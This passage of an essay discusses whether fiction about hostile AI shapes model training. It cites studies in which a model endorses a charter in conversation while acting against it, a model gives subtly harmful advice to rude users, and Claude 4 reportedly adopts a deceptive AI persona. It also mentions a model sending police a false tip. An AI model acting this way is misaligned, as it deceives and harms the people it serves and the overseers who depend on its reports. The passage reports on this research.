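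Such improvements can be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used documents to teach a model to assign trading ships according to a charter rather than for maximum profit. The model followed the charter in 90% of the cases where the two conflicted. When the researchers changed 2% of the later training examples to favour profit, that figure fell to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation.

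The AI Futures Project had already argued that later training matters more than what a model reads first, and that one more story is "a drop in the ocean". Rough arithmetic supports the second claim. A film script is perhaps 30,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of bad examples, equal to more than 180,000 scripts, which raised the rate of misaligned choices by six percentage points. A famous film would also prompt reviews and arguments, but 10,000 of those at 1,000 tokens each would total less than a five-hundredth of what Tice and colleagues added.

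The kind of character may matter as well as the amount of text. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people. In 100 of them, a helpful character responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. Afterwards the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. In other experiments, models picked up habits more readily from helpful characters than from dismissive ones. If this carries over to films, a model might learn less from the Terminator than from a more realistic character, a pleasant assistant that quietly betrays people. But training a model directly on these stories influences it far more than including one script among billions of web pages.

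Film-makers therefore have little reason to avoid such stories, and AI companies are better placed to address the problem. The companies can filter stories about hostile AI out of the training text or add better ones. *Special Persona Training* describes a project that wrote half a billion tokens of stories about benevolent, angelic creatures and told the model it was one of them, with mildly positive first results. Avoiding fiction wouldn't be enough, because models can also pick up personas from nonfiction. Transformer reports that during training, Claude 4 sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's published research.

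### The weakest premise

The argument is weakest where it assumes that AI resembles nuclear and pandemic risks in the ways that matter. AI lacks a past disaster or a single image for film-makers to draw on, which is a handicap they can work around. The harder problem is that stories helped most when they brought a neglected danger to someone who could ask experts about it and act on the answer. The heads of the AI companies already know about loss of control, experts disagree about how likely it is, and competition discourages any one company from slowing down.

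A narrower argument avoids most of these difficulties. A writer could take a failure that has already happened on a small scale, follow it step by step through an organisation, and make people who run or regulate such organisations wonder whether they would catch it. Experts don't have to agree about extinction to answer that question, and the story doesn't need 100 million viewers to raise it. After a drama based on the Philadelphia case, for example, a legislator might ask each AI company how long it would take to notice that one of its models had sent the police a false tip.
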